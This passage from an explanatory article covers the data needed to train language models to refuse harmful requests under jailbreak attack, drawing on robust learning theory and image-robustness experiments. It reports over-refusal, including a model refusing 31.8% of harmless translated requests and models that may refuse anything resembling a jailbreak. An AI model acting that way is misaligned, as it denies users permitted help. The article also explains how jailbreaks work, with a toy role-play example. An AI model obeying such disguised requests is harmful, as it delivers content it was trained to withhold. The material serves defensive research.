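# How much data it takes to train language models to refuse harmful requests under attack

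## Refusal as a learning problem, and what counts as an example

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, does not specifically teach the model to decline harmful requests. Developers do that later through refusal training, in which they train the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe answers. The model then declines most harmful requests that are worded plainly, but some people still get an answer by rephrasing the request, disguising it or repeating it.

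How many more examples a model would need to refuse harmful requests under attack is partly a question for learning theory, but the answer also depends on what researchers count as an example, because they use the word for several different things.

### How refusal training works

Most recipes start with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, writes or generates a good answer to each, and adjusts the model until it gives those answers high probability. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the successive word pieces of the target answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns. Training then lowers the loss

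$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad \mathcal{D}=\mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}},$$

an average over a pool that mixes ordinary instructions with refusal pairs. The refusals can be a small minority. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, cites earlier experiments in which a share of about 5% was often enough for safe answers to some 95% of toxic prompts.

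*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes one such pool. The company took unsafe prompts from two collections about dangerous content and two about common jailbreak techniques, and balanced them with safe prompts. It wrapped the unsafe prompts in templates that steered the answers towards a suitable kind of refusal, such as pointing the user to a prevention helpline when the prompt was about self-harm. A classifier then filtered the answers.

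A preference pair is a different kind of example, made up of one prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". NVIDIA chose safe answers over harmful ones for harmful prompts, and helpful answers over needless refusals for harmless prompts. Such pairs can train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. They can also train the language model directly, without a reward model, through a method called direct preference optimisation. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) applied this method after supervised fine-tuning.

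Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score answers. The model writes the answers, the scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older practice of basing the reward on whether the model had correctly refused. Because one prompt can produce any number of scored answers, the number of prompts is a poor measure of how much training took place.

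### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it complies. For example, a model might be trained to refuse only requests for a bakery's secret cake recipe. It declines when a user asks for the recipe directly. The user then asks for a scene from a play in which a baker reads the recipe aloud to an apprentice, and the model writes the scene with all the quantities in it. Both requests have the same harmful intent, which is the underlying thing asked for, whatever the wording.

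In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the attacker applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ and submits the result, $P_j=\mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$. The attack succeeds if a judge, usually another language model, finds that the answer fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge compares the answer with the original prompt because the transformation might also hide the intent from the judge.

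The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. A model can score zero by refusing everything, as OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* notes, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B on translated requests, it gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the harmful requests and refused 31.8% of their harmless counterparts.

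*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an influential early explanation of why jailbreaks work, proposing two causes. With competing objectives, a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. With mismatched generalisation, a prompt falls within what the model learned in pretraining but outside what its safety data covered, such as a request in an unusual encoding that the model can still read. Attacks built on these ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 taken from the developers' own red-teaming. Those models are long out of date, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the two causes, mismatched generalisation is still the one that makes jailbreaking a question about data, because if the safety examples cover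 too few kinds of request, one can ask how many more are needed and which kinds they should cover.

### Ordinary error and robust error

To ask that precisely, strip refusal down to two classes. Each request $x$ has a right response $y$, comply or refuse, and a classifier $h$ picks one of the two. If requests arrive from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the ordinary error is the chance of a wrong pick:

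$$\mathrm{er}(h;\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(h(x)\neq y\big).$$

An attacker gets to choose the wording, so the robust version needs one more ingredient. The perturbation set $\mathcal{U}(x)$ contains all the altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. For a harmful request it would hold every allowed rewording that keeps the harmful intent, the baker's monologue included; for a harmless request, every allowed rewording that stays harmless. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, write the robust error as

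$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y]\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the supremum takes the worst case over the set. A request therefore counts as an error if the classifier gets even one allowed rewording wrong. If the only allowed version is the request itself, $\mathcal{U}(x)=\{x\}$, the two errors are equal.

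Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error with a given confidence. Formally, for an error margin $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it is the smallest $m$ for which some learning rule, given $m$ independent examples, achieves error within $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier in a reference class with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution. Replacing ordinary error with robust error in this definition gives the sample complexity of learning under attack.

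Robust error can be much larger than average error. Suppose each request has 50 allowed rewordings and the classifier gets each one wrong with probability 2%, independently. Its average error is then 2%, while its robust error is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Real mistakes cluster, so the true figure would usually be lower, but the gap also appears in practice. Neuwinger and colleagues build their prompts from templates, sentences with blanks that they fill with different harmful terms. Templates that drew unsafe answers from a model with some fills but not others produced 60–100% of all unsafe answers. Testing one fill per template would have missed roughly half of the templates that could draw an unsafe answer.

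This is also why attack success rate differs from robust error. Attack success rate is an average over the prompts a tester tried, while robust error counts a request as a failure if any prompt the attacker could have tried would succeed.

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) treat a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the model becomes less likely to refuse a request when it is presented differently, even though its intent is the same. Their training data pair each harmful request with a jailbroken version, and the model learns to respond to both in the same way.

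### What "amount of red-team data" can mean

Red-team data are prompts that people or programs write to make a model misbehave, collected for training or testing. Reported sizes vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what is counted as one example. Neuwinger and colleagues started with 2,500 harmful requests in English and ended with 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. Each request yielded three templates per language, and each template was filled in five ways, so one request could become 15 harmful prompts in every language. Harmless and culturally adapted versions made up the rest. They acknowledge that the scale comes from varying each seed request rather than collecting more.

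*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) deliberately counts hazards and attacks separately. A hazard is a kind of harm, an attack is a mechanism for eliciting it, and any attack can be combined with any hazard. The benchmark has 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and 12 attacks. A full account of training requires at least six quantities, including some that a benchmark does not need.

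| Quantity | What it counts | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intents | Different harmful things to ask for | 2,500 seed requests (Neuwinger and colleagues) |
| Attack families | Different kinds of disguise or pressure | 12 attacks across 8 categories (Maple and colleagues) |
| Variants per family | Rewordings within one kind of disguise | No settled norm |
| Harmless examples | Requests that the model should answer | About 207,000 for the same 2,500 seeds (Neuwinger and colleagues) |
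| Training steps | Updates to the model | 13,000 for the supervised stage, all subjects together (*Nemotron 3 Nano*) |
| Search computing | Work spent finding prompts that beat the model | One attacker model trained against each target, for testing (Han and colleagues) |

These distinctions matter because two datasets with the same number of prompts can be very different. Suppose a developer puts 200 harmful intents through 10 attack families and writes 5 variants of each combination, which gives 200 × 10 × 5 = 10,000 prompts. The dataset has 200 examples of which subjects are off limits, but it may have only 10 distinct lessons about whether a disguise should change the answer, because the 1,000 prompts in each family all rely on the same trick. Writing 50 variants instead of 5 would make the dataset ten times larger without changing either number. Another developer could also reach 10,000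 prompts with 50 intents, 100 attack families and 2 variants of each combination.

The way a developer tests the model can hide all this. If the developer holds back a random tenth of the 10,000 prompts, the chance that a held-back prompt has none of its four sibling variants in the training data is about 1 in 10,000, so a good score mostly shows that the model handles near-copies. Holding back whole intents tests new subjects under familiar disguises. Neuwinger and colleagues did this by reserving 500 of their 2,500 seeds, with all their descendants, for testing. Testing unfamiliar disguises requires holding back whole families, and the made-up file has only ten.

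Ten is a rough count that depends on how finely one sorts. The taxonomy behind the MLCommons benchmark has four families, divided into eight categories and then seventeen mechanisms. Variants still have some value. Neuwinger and colleagues compared seven models and found that, when seed requests already contained an adversarial framing, paraphrased templates broke every model more often than the main template did, by up to 3.7 percentage points. The paraphrases had no such effect on plain, direct requests.

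A worse flaw is that the file contains no harmless prompts, so a classifier that refuses everything makes no mistakes on it. Adding plain harmless questions would only partly help, since the model could still learn to refuse anything that looks disguised. Maple and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own results. Across eight open-weight models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, yet three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Possible explanations are that these models are robust, that the automated judge made errors, that the models didn't understand the altered prompts, or that they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, regardless of content. Testing them on harmless requests in the same disguises would help distinguish these explanations.

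Training steps and compute can change the outcome even when the prompts stay the same. Han and colleagues trained a model on only 100 harmful prompts and their jailbroken versions. When the model trained on new answers it generated at every step, it resisted nearly 99% of attacks on unseen harmful requests, even from an attacker model that had adapted to it. Supervised fine-tuning on stored answers to the same prompts did less well, a difference that would not show up if the methods were compared only by dataset size.

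### Where the comparison with image classifiers strains

Much of the use of the robust-error formula comes from research on images, where the perturbation set is easy to write down. A typical rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. This limit only roughly captures "looks the same to a person", but it gives researchers a common standard for comparing results. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness and found that most relied on image experiments alone. Some care is therefore needed in applying the field's usual conclusion, that robustness needs more samples, to language models.

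Nobody has a comparable rule for requests. The number of words changed doesn't determine whether the intent has changed, since a request can keep its intent when every word is replaced or lose it when one is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the difficulty to the defender's goal. Limiting changes makes sense for an image classifier because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. A harmful answer is unwelcome after any input, so refusal has no natural limit of this kind. The theory takes the set $\mathcal{U}(x)$ as given, but for refusal no developer can list it. A guarantee for one choice of $\mathcal{U}$ covers only an attacker who stays inside it.

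The labels are also less clear-cut. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes a yes-or-no function for objectionable answers, though it acknowledges that the judgement is often subjective. Safety experts who rated a sample of Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Harm also comes in degrees. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. It fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Their replacement for refusal training scores the answer instead of sorting the request, with a reward $r = h\cdot s$, where $h$ is now helpfulness and $s$ is safety, each between 0 and 1. Unlike a two-class label, this reward can rank answers by degree. A very helpful answer with a mild violation ($h=0.9$, $s=0.5$)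 scores 0.45, less than the 0.6 for a safe reply that offers some useful alternatives ($h=0.6$, $s=1$).

Unlike a classifier, which returns one label, a language model assigns a probability to every possible text. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that two models can both refuse a request, and so have the same attack success rate, even though one assigns far more probability to continuations that turn harmful. Sampling many answers from each model, rather than one, could reveal this difference.

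Pretraining complicates the counting most of all. Sample complexity describes a learner that starts with a class of possible classifiers and no other information about the task. Before refusal training starts, a language model has already trained on a great deal of text about crime, danger and deceit, which is presumably why a few hundred refusals can teach it so much. Pretraining also gives it skills, such as following a request in an odd encoding, that the refusals may not cover. The prior knowledge lowers the number of examples a developer needs and the extra skills raise it, and a theorem about a learner without pretraining can't show which effect is larger.

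## A simple case where robustness needs many more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest proof that an attacker can raise the number of examples a learner needs. It uses an invented classification task that involves no language or pretraining and is simple enough to analyse exactly. One training example is enough to bring the ordinary error below 1%, but the robust error, measured under attack, stays near one half for every learning algorithm until the number of examples reaches a level that grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements in each input. The task is very different from refusal, but it shows why robustness needs extra examples and which changes to the problem reduce how many are needed.

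### Two overlapping clouds

An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, like the pixel values of an image, and belongs to class $+1$ or class $-1$ with equal probability. Inputs in class $+1$ scatter around a point $\theta^\star$ that the learner doesn't know, and inputs in class $-1$ scatter around its mirror image:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad y\in\{-1,+1\},\qquad \|\theta^\star\|_2=\sqrt d .$$

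A typical coordinate of $\theta^\star$ therefore has a size of about 1. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise $\sigma$ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. With a million coordinates and $\sigma=d^{1/4}/3$, the noise on each coordinate is about 10.5, so a single coordinate provides almost no evidence. A classifier succeeds here by adding up the weak evidence from all million coordinates.

The attacker may move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the same kind of limit that image researchers use:

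$$\mathcal{U}(x)=\{x' : |x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } j\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the alteration, not an error margin. If it is very small, at most $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is enough for 1% robust error too. For larger alterations, up to $\tfrac14$, a simple classifier reaches 1% once it has on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. No algorithm can do so with many fewer. Below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. The number of examples needed, $n$, therefore satisfies

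$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\;\le\;c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ don't depend on $d$. A classifier can get an error of one half without learning anything, by giving every input the same label. No attacker can fool it on one class, and it is always wrong on the other. A model that refuses everything is in the same position if half of its requests are harmless.

### How averaging overcomes the attacker

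The upper bound needs only a very simple learner, which averages the training examples and uses the average as a set of weights:

$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,\qquad f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\,\langle \hat w, x\rangle .$$

Multiplying each example by its label $y_i$ flips the sign of the class $-1$ examples, so all $n$ examples scatter around $\theta^\star$. Averaging them then reduces the noise. If every entry of $\theta^\star$ is 1, each weight is 1 plus an error, $\hat w_j = 1+(\sigma/\sqrt n)\,g_j$, where $g_j$ is a standard normal variable.

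With one example, a million coordinates and $\sigma=d^{1/4}/3$, the errors in the weights are about ten times as large as the true values. This hardly matters on an unaltered input, because the errors are negative as often as positive and are independent of the noise in the new input, so they nearly cancel over a million coordinates. The score $\langle\hat w,x\rangle$ is on average about nine standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the ordinary error rate is far below one in a billion.

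An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling. Moving coordinate $j$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts lowers the score by $\varepsilon|\hat w_j|$, and the attacker can do this in every coordinate at once. A weight that is pure error is as useful to the attacker as one that carries real information. On a typical input, the classifier holds out only if

$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d|\hat w_j|\;<\;\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\hat w_j\;\approx\;1 .$$

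When errors dominate the weights, the mean absolute weight is about $\sigma\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, and the condition becomes $n>\tfrac{2}{\pi}\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Because $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, this gives the $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ in the theorem.

With the same noise, one example and $d$ = 1 million, the mean absolute weight is about 8.4, so changing each coordinate by 0.12, roughly a hundredth of the noise, is enough to flip the classification of a typical input. An attacker with $\varepsilon=0.25$ flips almost all of them. With the exact mean absolute weight instead of the approximation, the condition for this $\varepsilon$ first holds at about 4.6 examples for $d$ = 1 million and 46.1 for $d$ = 100 million. The attacker still succeeds about half of the time at that point. Bringing the robust error under 1% takes 6 examples for $d$ = 1 million and 50 for $d$ = 100 million,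 so a hundredfold increase in dimension raises the number of examples needed roughly tenfold.

These counts are much smaller than the number of examples the theorem guarantees is enough. Schmidt and colleagues' proof, which also assumes less noise, uses $64\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, or 4,000 at a million dimensions. The theorem is useful for understanding how the number of examples needed grows, but not for deciding how many to collect.

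### One shift that defeats every algorithm

The lower bound shows that, in high enough dimensions, no algorithm, even one more sophisticated than averaging, can achieve robustness with only a few examples. The proof makes no assumptions about how the algorithm works.

Let nature pick $\theta^\star$ at random, with each coordinate a standard normal variable. After seeing $n$ examples, a learner that reasons perfectly still doesn't know $\theta^\star$. What it knows is a bell curve centred on

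$$\mu'=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z,\qquad \bar z=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

Given only the training data, a new input from class $+1$ therefore comes from a cloud centred on $\mu'$, and one from class $-1$ comes from an identical cloud centred on $-\mu'$. The attacker subtracts $\mu'$ from every input in the first class and adds it to every input in the second. Both clouds are then centred on the origin, so the two classes are indistinguishable. Any classifier trained on this data has error rates on the two classes that add up to one, so its average error rate is one half.

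The attacker can make this move only if no coordinate of $\mu'$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. Working out how often that happens gives

$$\text{expected robust error}\;\ge\;\frac12\,\mathbb{P}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\max_j|v_j|\le\varepsilon\Big],$$

with $v_1,\dots,v_d$ independent standard normal variables. The largest of $d$ such variables is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ in size, which is how the logarithm enters the bound.

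For the numbers above and $d$ = 100 million, the formula gives a robust error of at least 50% with one example and at least about 35% with two. It gives no useful limit for three or more examples, or for even one example when $d$ is a million. The best algorithm could therefore need far fewer than the 50 examples that averaging takes at 100 million dimensions. As $d$ grows, however, the two bounds on the number of examples grow at the same rate, apart from the logarithm.

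The shift depends on the training data, not the classifier, so the same shift works against every algorithm trained on those examples. It works on about half of all new inputs without being adjusted for each one. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the familiar observation that alterations designed to fool one neural network often fool another.

### Data for which the extra cost disappears

In a second invented task, every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$, like a pixel that is either white or black. The two classes have opposite patterns, and each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. Schmidt and colleagues again choose $\tau$ so that a classifier trained on one example has an ordinary error of at most 1%. In a million dimensions, $\tau=0.04$ is enough, so each pixel matches the pattern only 54% of the time.

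Linear classifiers, which add up weighted coordinates as the averaged classifier does, need about as many examples here as before. Against alterations comparable in size to $\tau$, they need on the order of $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. Against alterations larger than $3\tau$, or 0.12 in this case, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

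A single example is again enough for a robust error of at most 1% if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to $+1$ when it is zero or more and to $-1$ otherwise. This rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. For example, if an attacker lowers a pixel from $+1$ to 0.75, rounding returns it to $+1$.

Without an attacker the two tasks are equally easy, but under attack the Gaussian task needs about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as the binary one. In the binary task the learner can first undo every allowed alteration, because an altered pixel no longer looks like a genuine one. It can't do this in the Gaussian task, because a shifted input still looks like an ordinary one. How many extra examples robustness requires therefore depends on the data and on what the learner can compute.

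Xiong and colleagues caution that most of the formal results in the literature they surveyed rest on simple synthetic data like this, and on assumptions that real datasets don't meet.

### What happened with real images

Schmidt and colleagues then tested three sets of real images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They trained networks on subsets of different sizes using adversarial training, which searches for the alterations that most increase the current network's loss and trains on the altered images. For each subset size, they kept the best result over several settings, to measure the effect of the data rather than of one particular network.

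In these experiments, models needed considerably more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without one. SVHN gives the most direct evidence because it has more than 600,000 training images, enough for ordinary accuracy to level off. Ordinary accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy reached its maximum.

MNIST behaved more like the binary task. Networks reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images. Most pixels in MNIST are close to fully black or fully white, so Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of the network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed substantially fewer training images to reach a given accuracy under attack. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts for colour photographs.

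On CIFAR-10, the hard case, the network classified every training image correctly even under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, its test accuracy was about 87%. The network therefore failed to carry its robustness over from the training images to new ones. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small.

The training procedure also affects robustness, so a shortage of images may not fully explain poor results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, where robust test accuracy peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and then falls substantially as training continues. A developer who stops training at the wrong time therefore gets a less robust network from the same images.

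### The extra examples need no labels

Two groups working independently in 2019 asked whether the additional examples had to come with labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, both proved that in the two-cloud task they do not. Their method, self-training, has three steps:

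1. Train an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones.
3. Train the final classifier on the guessed labels, this time with robustness as the goal.

The method works because guessing the labels requires only good ordinary accuracy, which the labelled examples already give. In the worked case with a million dimensions, one labelled example gives a classifier that misclassifies fewer than one unaltered input in a billion. Its guesses for six unlabelled inputs are as good as true labels, and averaging those six brings the robust error below 1%. Uesato and colleagues prove the general version, in which one labelled example and on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs are enough.

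Carmon and colleagues allow the first classifier to be wrong on up to a third of inputs. An input with the wrong label enters the average with its sign flipped and cancels one with the right label, so with a third of the labels wrong the average keeps about a third of its signal. The noise shrinks as inputs are added, so the average still turns towards $\theta^\star$, but it needs more inputs than it would with correct labels. The constant in their guarantee is 288 for unlabelled examples and 4 for labelled ones, with the same dependence on $d$ and $\varepsilon$.

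Uesato and colleagues also give a reason that doesn't depend on the Gaussian task. The robust error of any classifier $f$ is at most the sum of two parts:

$$R_{\mathcal U}(f)\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{P}\big(f(x)\neq y\big)}_{\text{ordinary error}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{P}\big(\exists\,x'\in\mathcal U(x): f(x')\neq f(x)\big)}_{\text{instability}} .$$

The second part doesn't contain $y$, so measuring whether an answer changes under attack requires only the input and the classifier, not the correct answer. Instability was also the larger part in practice. They cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87% ordinary accuracy and 46% accuracy under attack. Out of every 100 test images, it misclassified 13 without any attack and another 41 only when they were altered.

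Both groups then tested how much the labels helped on real images. They compared three training sets: a small labelled set, the same set plus many more images without labels, and the same set plus those extra images with labels.

| Dataset and source | Labelled images | Extra images | Robust accuracy, labelled set only | With extra images, no labels | With extra images and their labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
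| CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, Uesato and colleagues | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, Carmon and colleagues | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

In each row, the extra images add more than ten percentage points, and their labels add less than two. When Uesato and colleagues gave half of the extra images random wrong labels, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points and stayed above that of every method that used no extra images.

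Extra images did not improve robustness without adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. With ordinary self-training, the network reached 96.4% accuracy without an attack and 0% under attack. With robust self-training, the same images gave 62.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.4% for the best comparable method without them. About 100,000 of the added images provided roughly half of the gain, so returns were diminishing.

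### Which extra examples help

Unlabelled images are easy to collect because nobody has to look at them, but this also means that many of them may be irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues analysed this problem in the two-cloud task by mixing in inputs that were pure noise. If only a share $\alpha$ of the pool is relevant, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs as before, and so $1/\alpha^2$ times as many inputs altogether, or four times as many when half the pool is irrelevant. In their image experiments, a pool that was only half relevant still improved robustness noticeably.

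Uesato and colleagues found a case in which adding more images lowered robust accuracy. They drew the images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered through web searches and not checked by hand. With 200,000 of these images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack was 53.35%. With 500,000, it dropped to 48.99%, below the 52.58% of an earlier method that used no extra images. They attributed the drop to the larger number of images that didn't belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

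Carmon and colleagues took the same number of images from the same collection and gained seven points. Differences in filtering may explain part of the gap. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier with an eleventh class for images that belonged to none of the ten, whereas Uesato and colleagues ranked images by how confidently a ten-class network classified them. The groups also used different training losses and attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Uesato and colleagues also noticed that their original network couldn't fit their larger datasets, and a deeper network raised the result with 200,000 images to 56.30%.

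### Beyond the two clouds

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) proved in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* that the saving in labels holds for every data distribution, not only Gaussians, provided that some classifier in the reference class makes no robust errors. The number of labels then depends on $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal U}$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while giving all the altered versions of each input the same label. This number can be far smaller than the quantities that determine how many examples a robust learner needs in total. In one family of problems, a learner with unlabelled data needs only a constant number of labels, while a learner without it needs $n$, where $n$ can be arbitrarily large.

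The algorithm resembles self-training. It first learns a classifier with low ordinary error from the labelled examples, then uses it to label the rest and trains a robust learner on the result. The learner still needs as many inputs as it would have needed with full labels, but fewer of them have to be labelled in advance.

The guarantee weakens when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one has a robust error of $\eta$, the algorithm can reach an error of about $3\eta$ with few labels, so when the best achievable error is 5%, the guarantee is only 15%. Reaching $\eta$ can require as many labels as before, however much unlabelled data the learner has.

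### Generated images and the state of CIFAR-10

After 2019, researchers turned from collecting images to generating them. Wang and colleagues used 50 million generated images in 2023 to build the best of the ten CIFAR-10 models that *Auto-ART* (2026) tested. Its robust accuracy is 70.69%, again with each pixel altered by at most 8/255. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), by June 2026 it ranked fifth on RobustBench, the leaderboard most researchers in the area use. A deeper network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first, so the record is somewhat higher than 70.69%.

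Going from 47% to about 71% took a thousand times as many images, but larger networks and better training methods also contributed to the improvement. The networks still misclassified close to three in ten test images after alterations that people would barely notice. Robust networks also remain less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies of 82–94% on unaltered images for the CIFAR-10 models it evaluated against such alterations, compared with 99.44% for its reference model, which was trained without attacks.

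### What carries over to refusal

None of these experiments involved language models, so anything they imply about refusal is an inference. The safest inference is that ten thousand disguised prompts may need no more labelling than the few hundred requests they were made from. A developer who disguises a request already known to be harmful or harmless still knows the right response, because the disguise doesn't change the intent. Han and colleagues' consistency training relies on this and, in the terms of Uesato and colleagues, reduces instability.

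The scarce data is probably different in the two settings. In the image experiments, attacks are easy to obtain because a computer can search the small range of allowed alterations to any picture, but the learner runs short of fresh pictures. With refusal, fresh harmful requests are fairly easy to write, but the set of allowed rewordings is unknown, so the theorems can't be used to calculate how many disguises a developer must collect. If the analogy holds at all, the extra data that refusal training needs is mostly varied attack inputs. The results on irrelevant images also suggest that a large batch of disguises no attacker would use might add little, or even do harm.

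Reliable labels can also be hard to get, as the experts' doubts about Neuwinger and colleagues' "harmless" labels showed. Where people disagree about the right response, no classifier can match every label, and Attias and colleagues' guarantee weakens to an error of at most three times the best achievable. Uesato and colleagues' finding that training can work despite wrong labels is encouraging, but it comes from photographs whose true class was not in dispute.

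The square root of $d$ has no direct counterpart for text, because a request has no agreed number of dimensions. The lower bound also assumes a learner that has to cope with almost any $\theta^\star$. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with prior information about the right answer could need fewer examples than the bound requires, and pretraining supplies a great deal of such information. Pretraining might also allow something like the rounding step. A model that could restate a disguised request in plain words, and then judge the restatement, would undo many disguises without training on each one. Extra training examples would matter most for the disguises it couldn't undo.

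## The worst case over all data: no extra examples, but a different learner

The two-cloud task covers only one distribution of examples, and a developer seldom knows in advance what requests people will send. Learning theorists therefore also look for guarantees that hold for every possible distribution. Two proofs from 2026 show that an attacker increases the worst-case number of examples a learner needs by at most a constant factor. However, the learner has to train many classifiers and take a vote among them, because the usual method, training one robust classifier, can fail however much data it gets.

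### A guarantee for every distribution

Theorists call this kind of guarantee PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". The learner's error is compared with that of the best classifier in a fixed class, such as all neural networks of one design. As in the definition of sample complexity, $\varepsilon$ is the error margin and $\delta$ is the failure probability. The realizable case assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors, and the agnostic case drops that assumption. Robust PAC learning is the same problem with robust error in place of ordinary error.

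The number of examples depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose each request has a danger score, and each classifier refuses everything at or above some threshold. For a request that scores 40, a threshold of 30 gives a refusal and a threshold of 50 gives an answer, so the class can label one request both ways. With two requests that score 40 and 60, no threshold refuses the first and answers the second, so the VC dimension is 1. If each classifier instead refuses everything between two thresholds, the VC dimension is 2. This class can label two requests in every way, but with three requests it can't refuse the lowest and highest scoring ones while answering the one in the middle.

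Write $v$ for the VC dimension. In the realizable case, ordinary learning takes

$$m \;\approx\; \frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, up to a constant factor. That many are enough for every distribution, and for the hardest distributions no learner can manage with many fewer. The method hardly matters. A learner that picks any classifier in the class with no mistakes on the training set comes within a logarithmic factor of this number.

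### One robust classifier may not be enough

The natural way to handle an attacker is robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set:

$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ \sup_{z\in\mathcal U(x_i)}\mathbb 1[h(z)\neq y_i].$$

Adversarial training is a practical approximation of this rule. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proved that the rule, like every other proper learner (one that must choose its answer from the class), can fail even when the VC dimension is 1.

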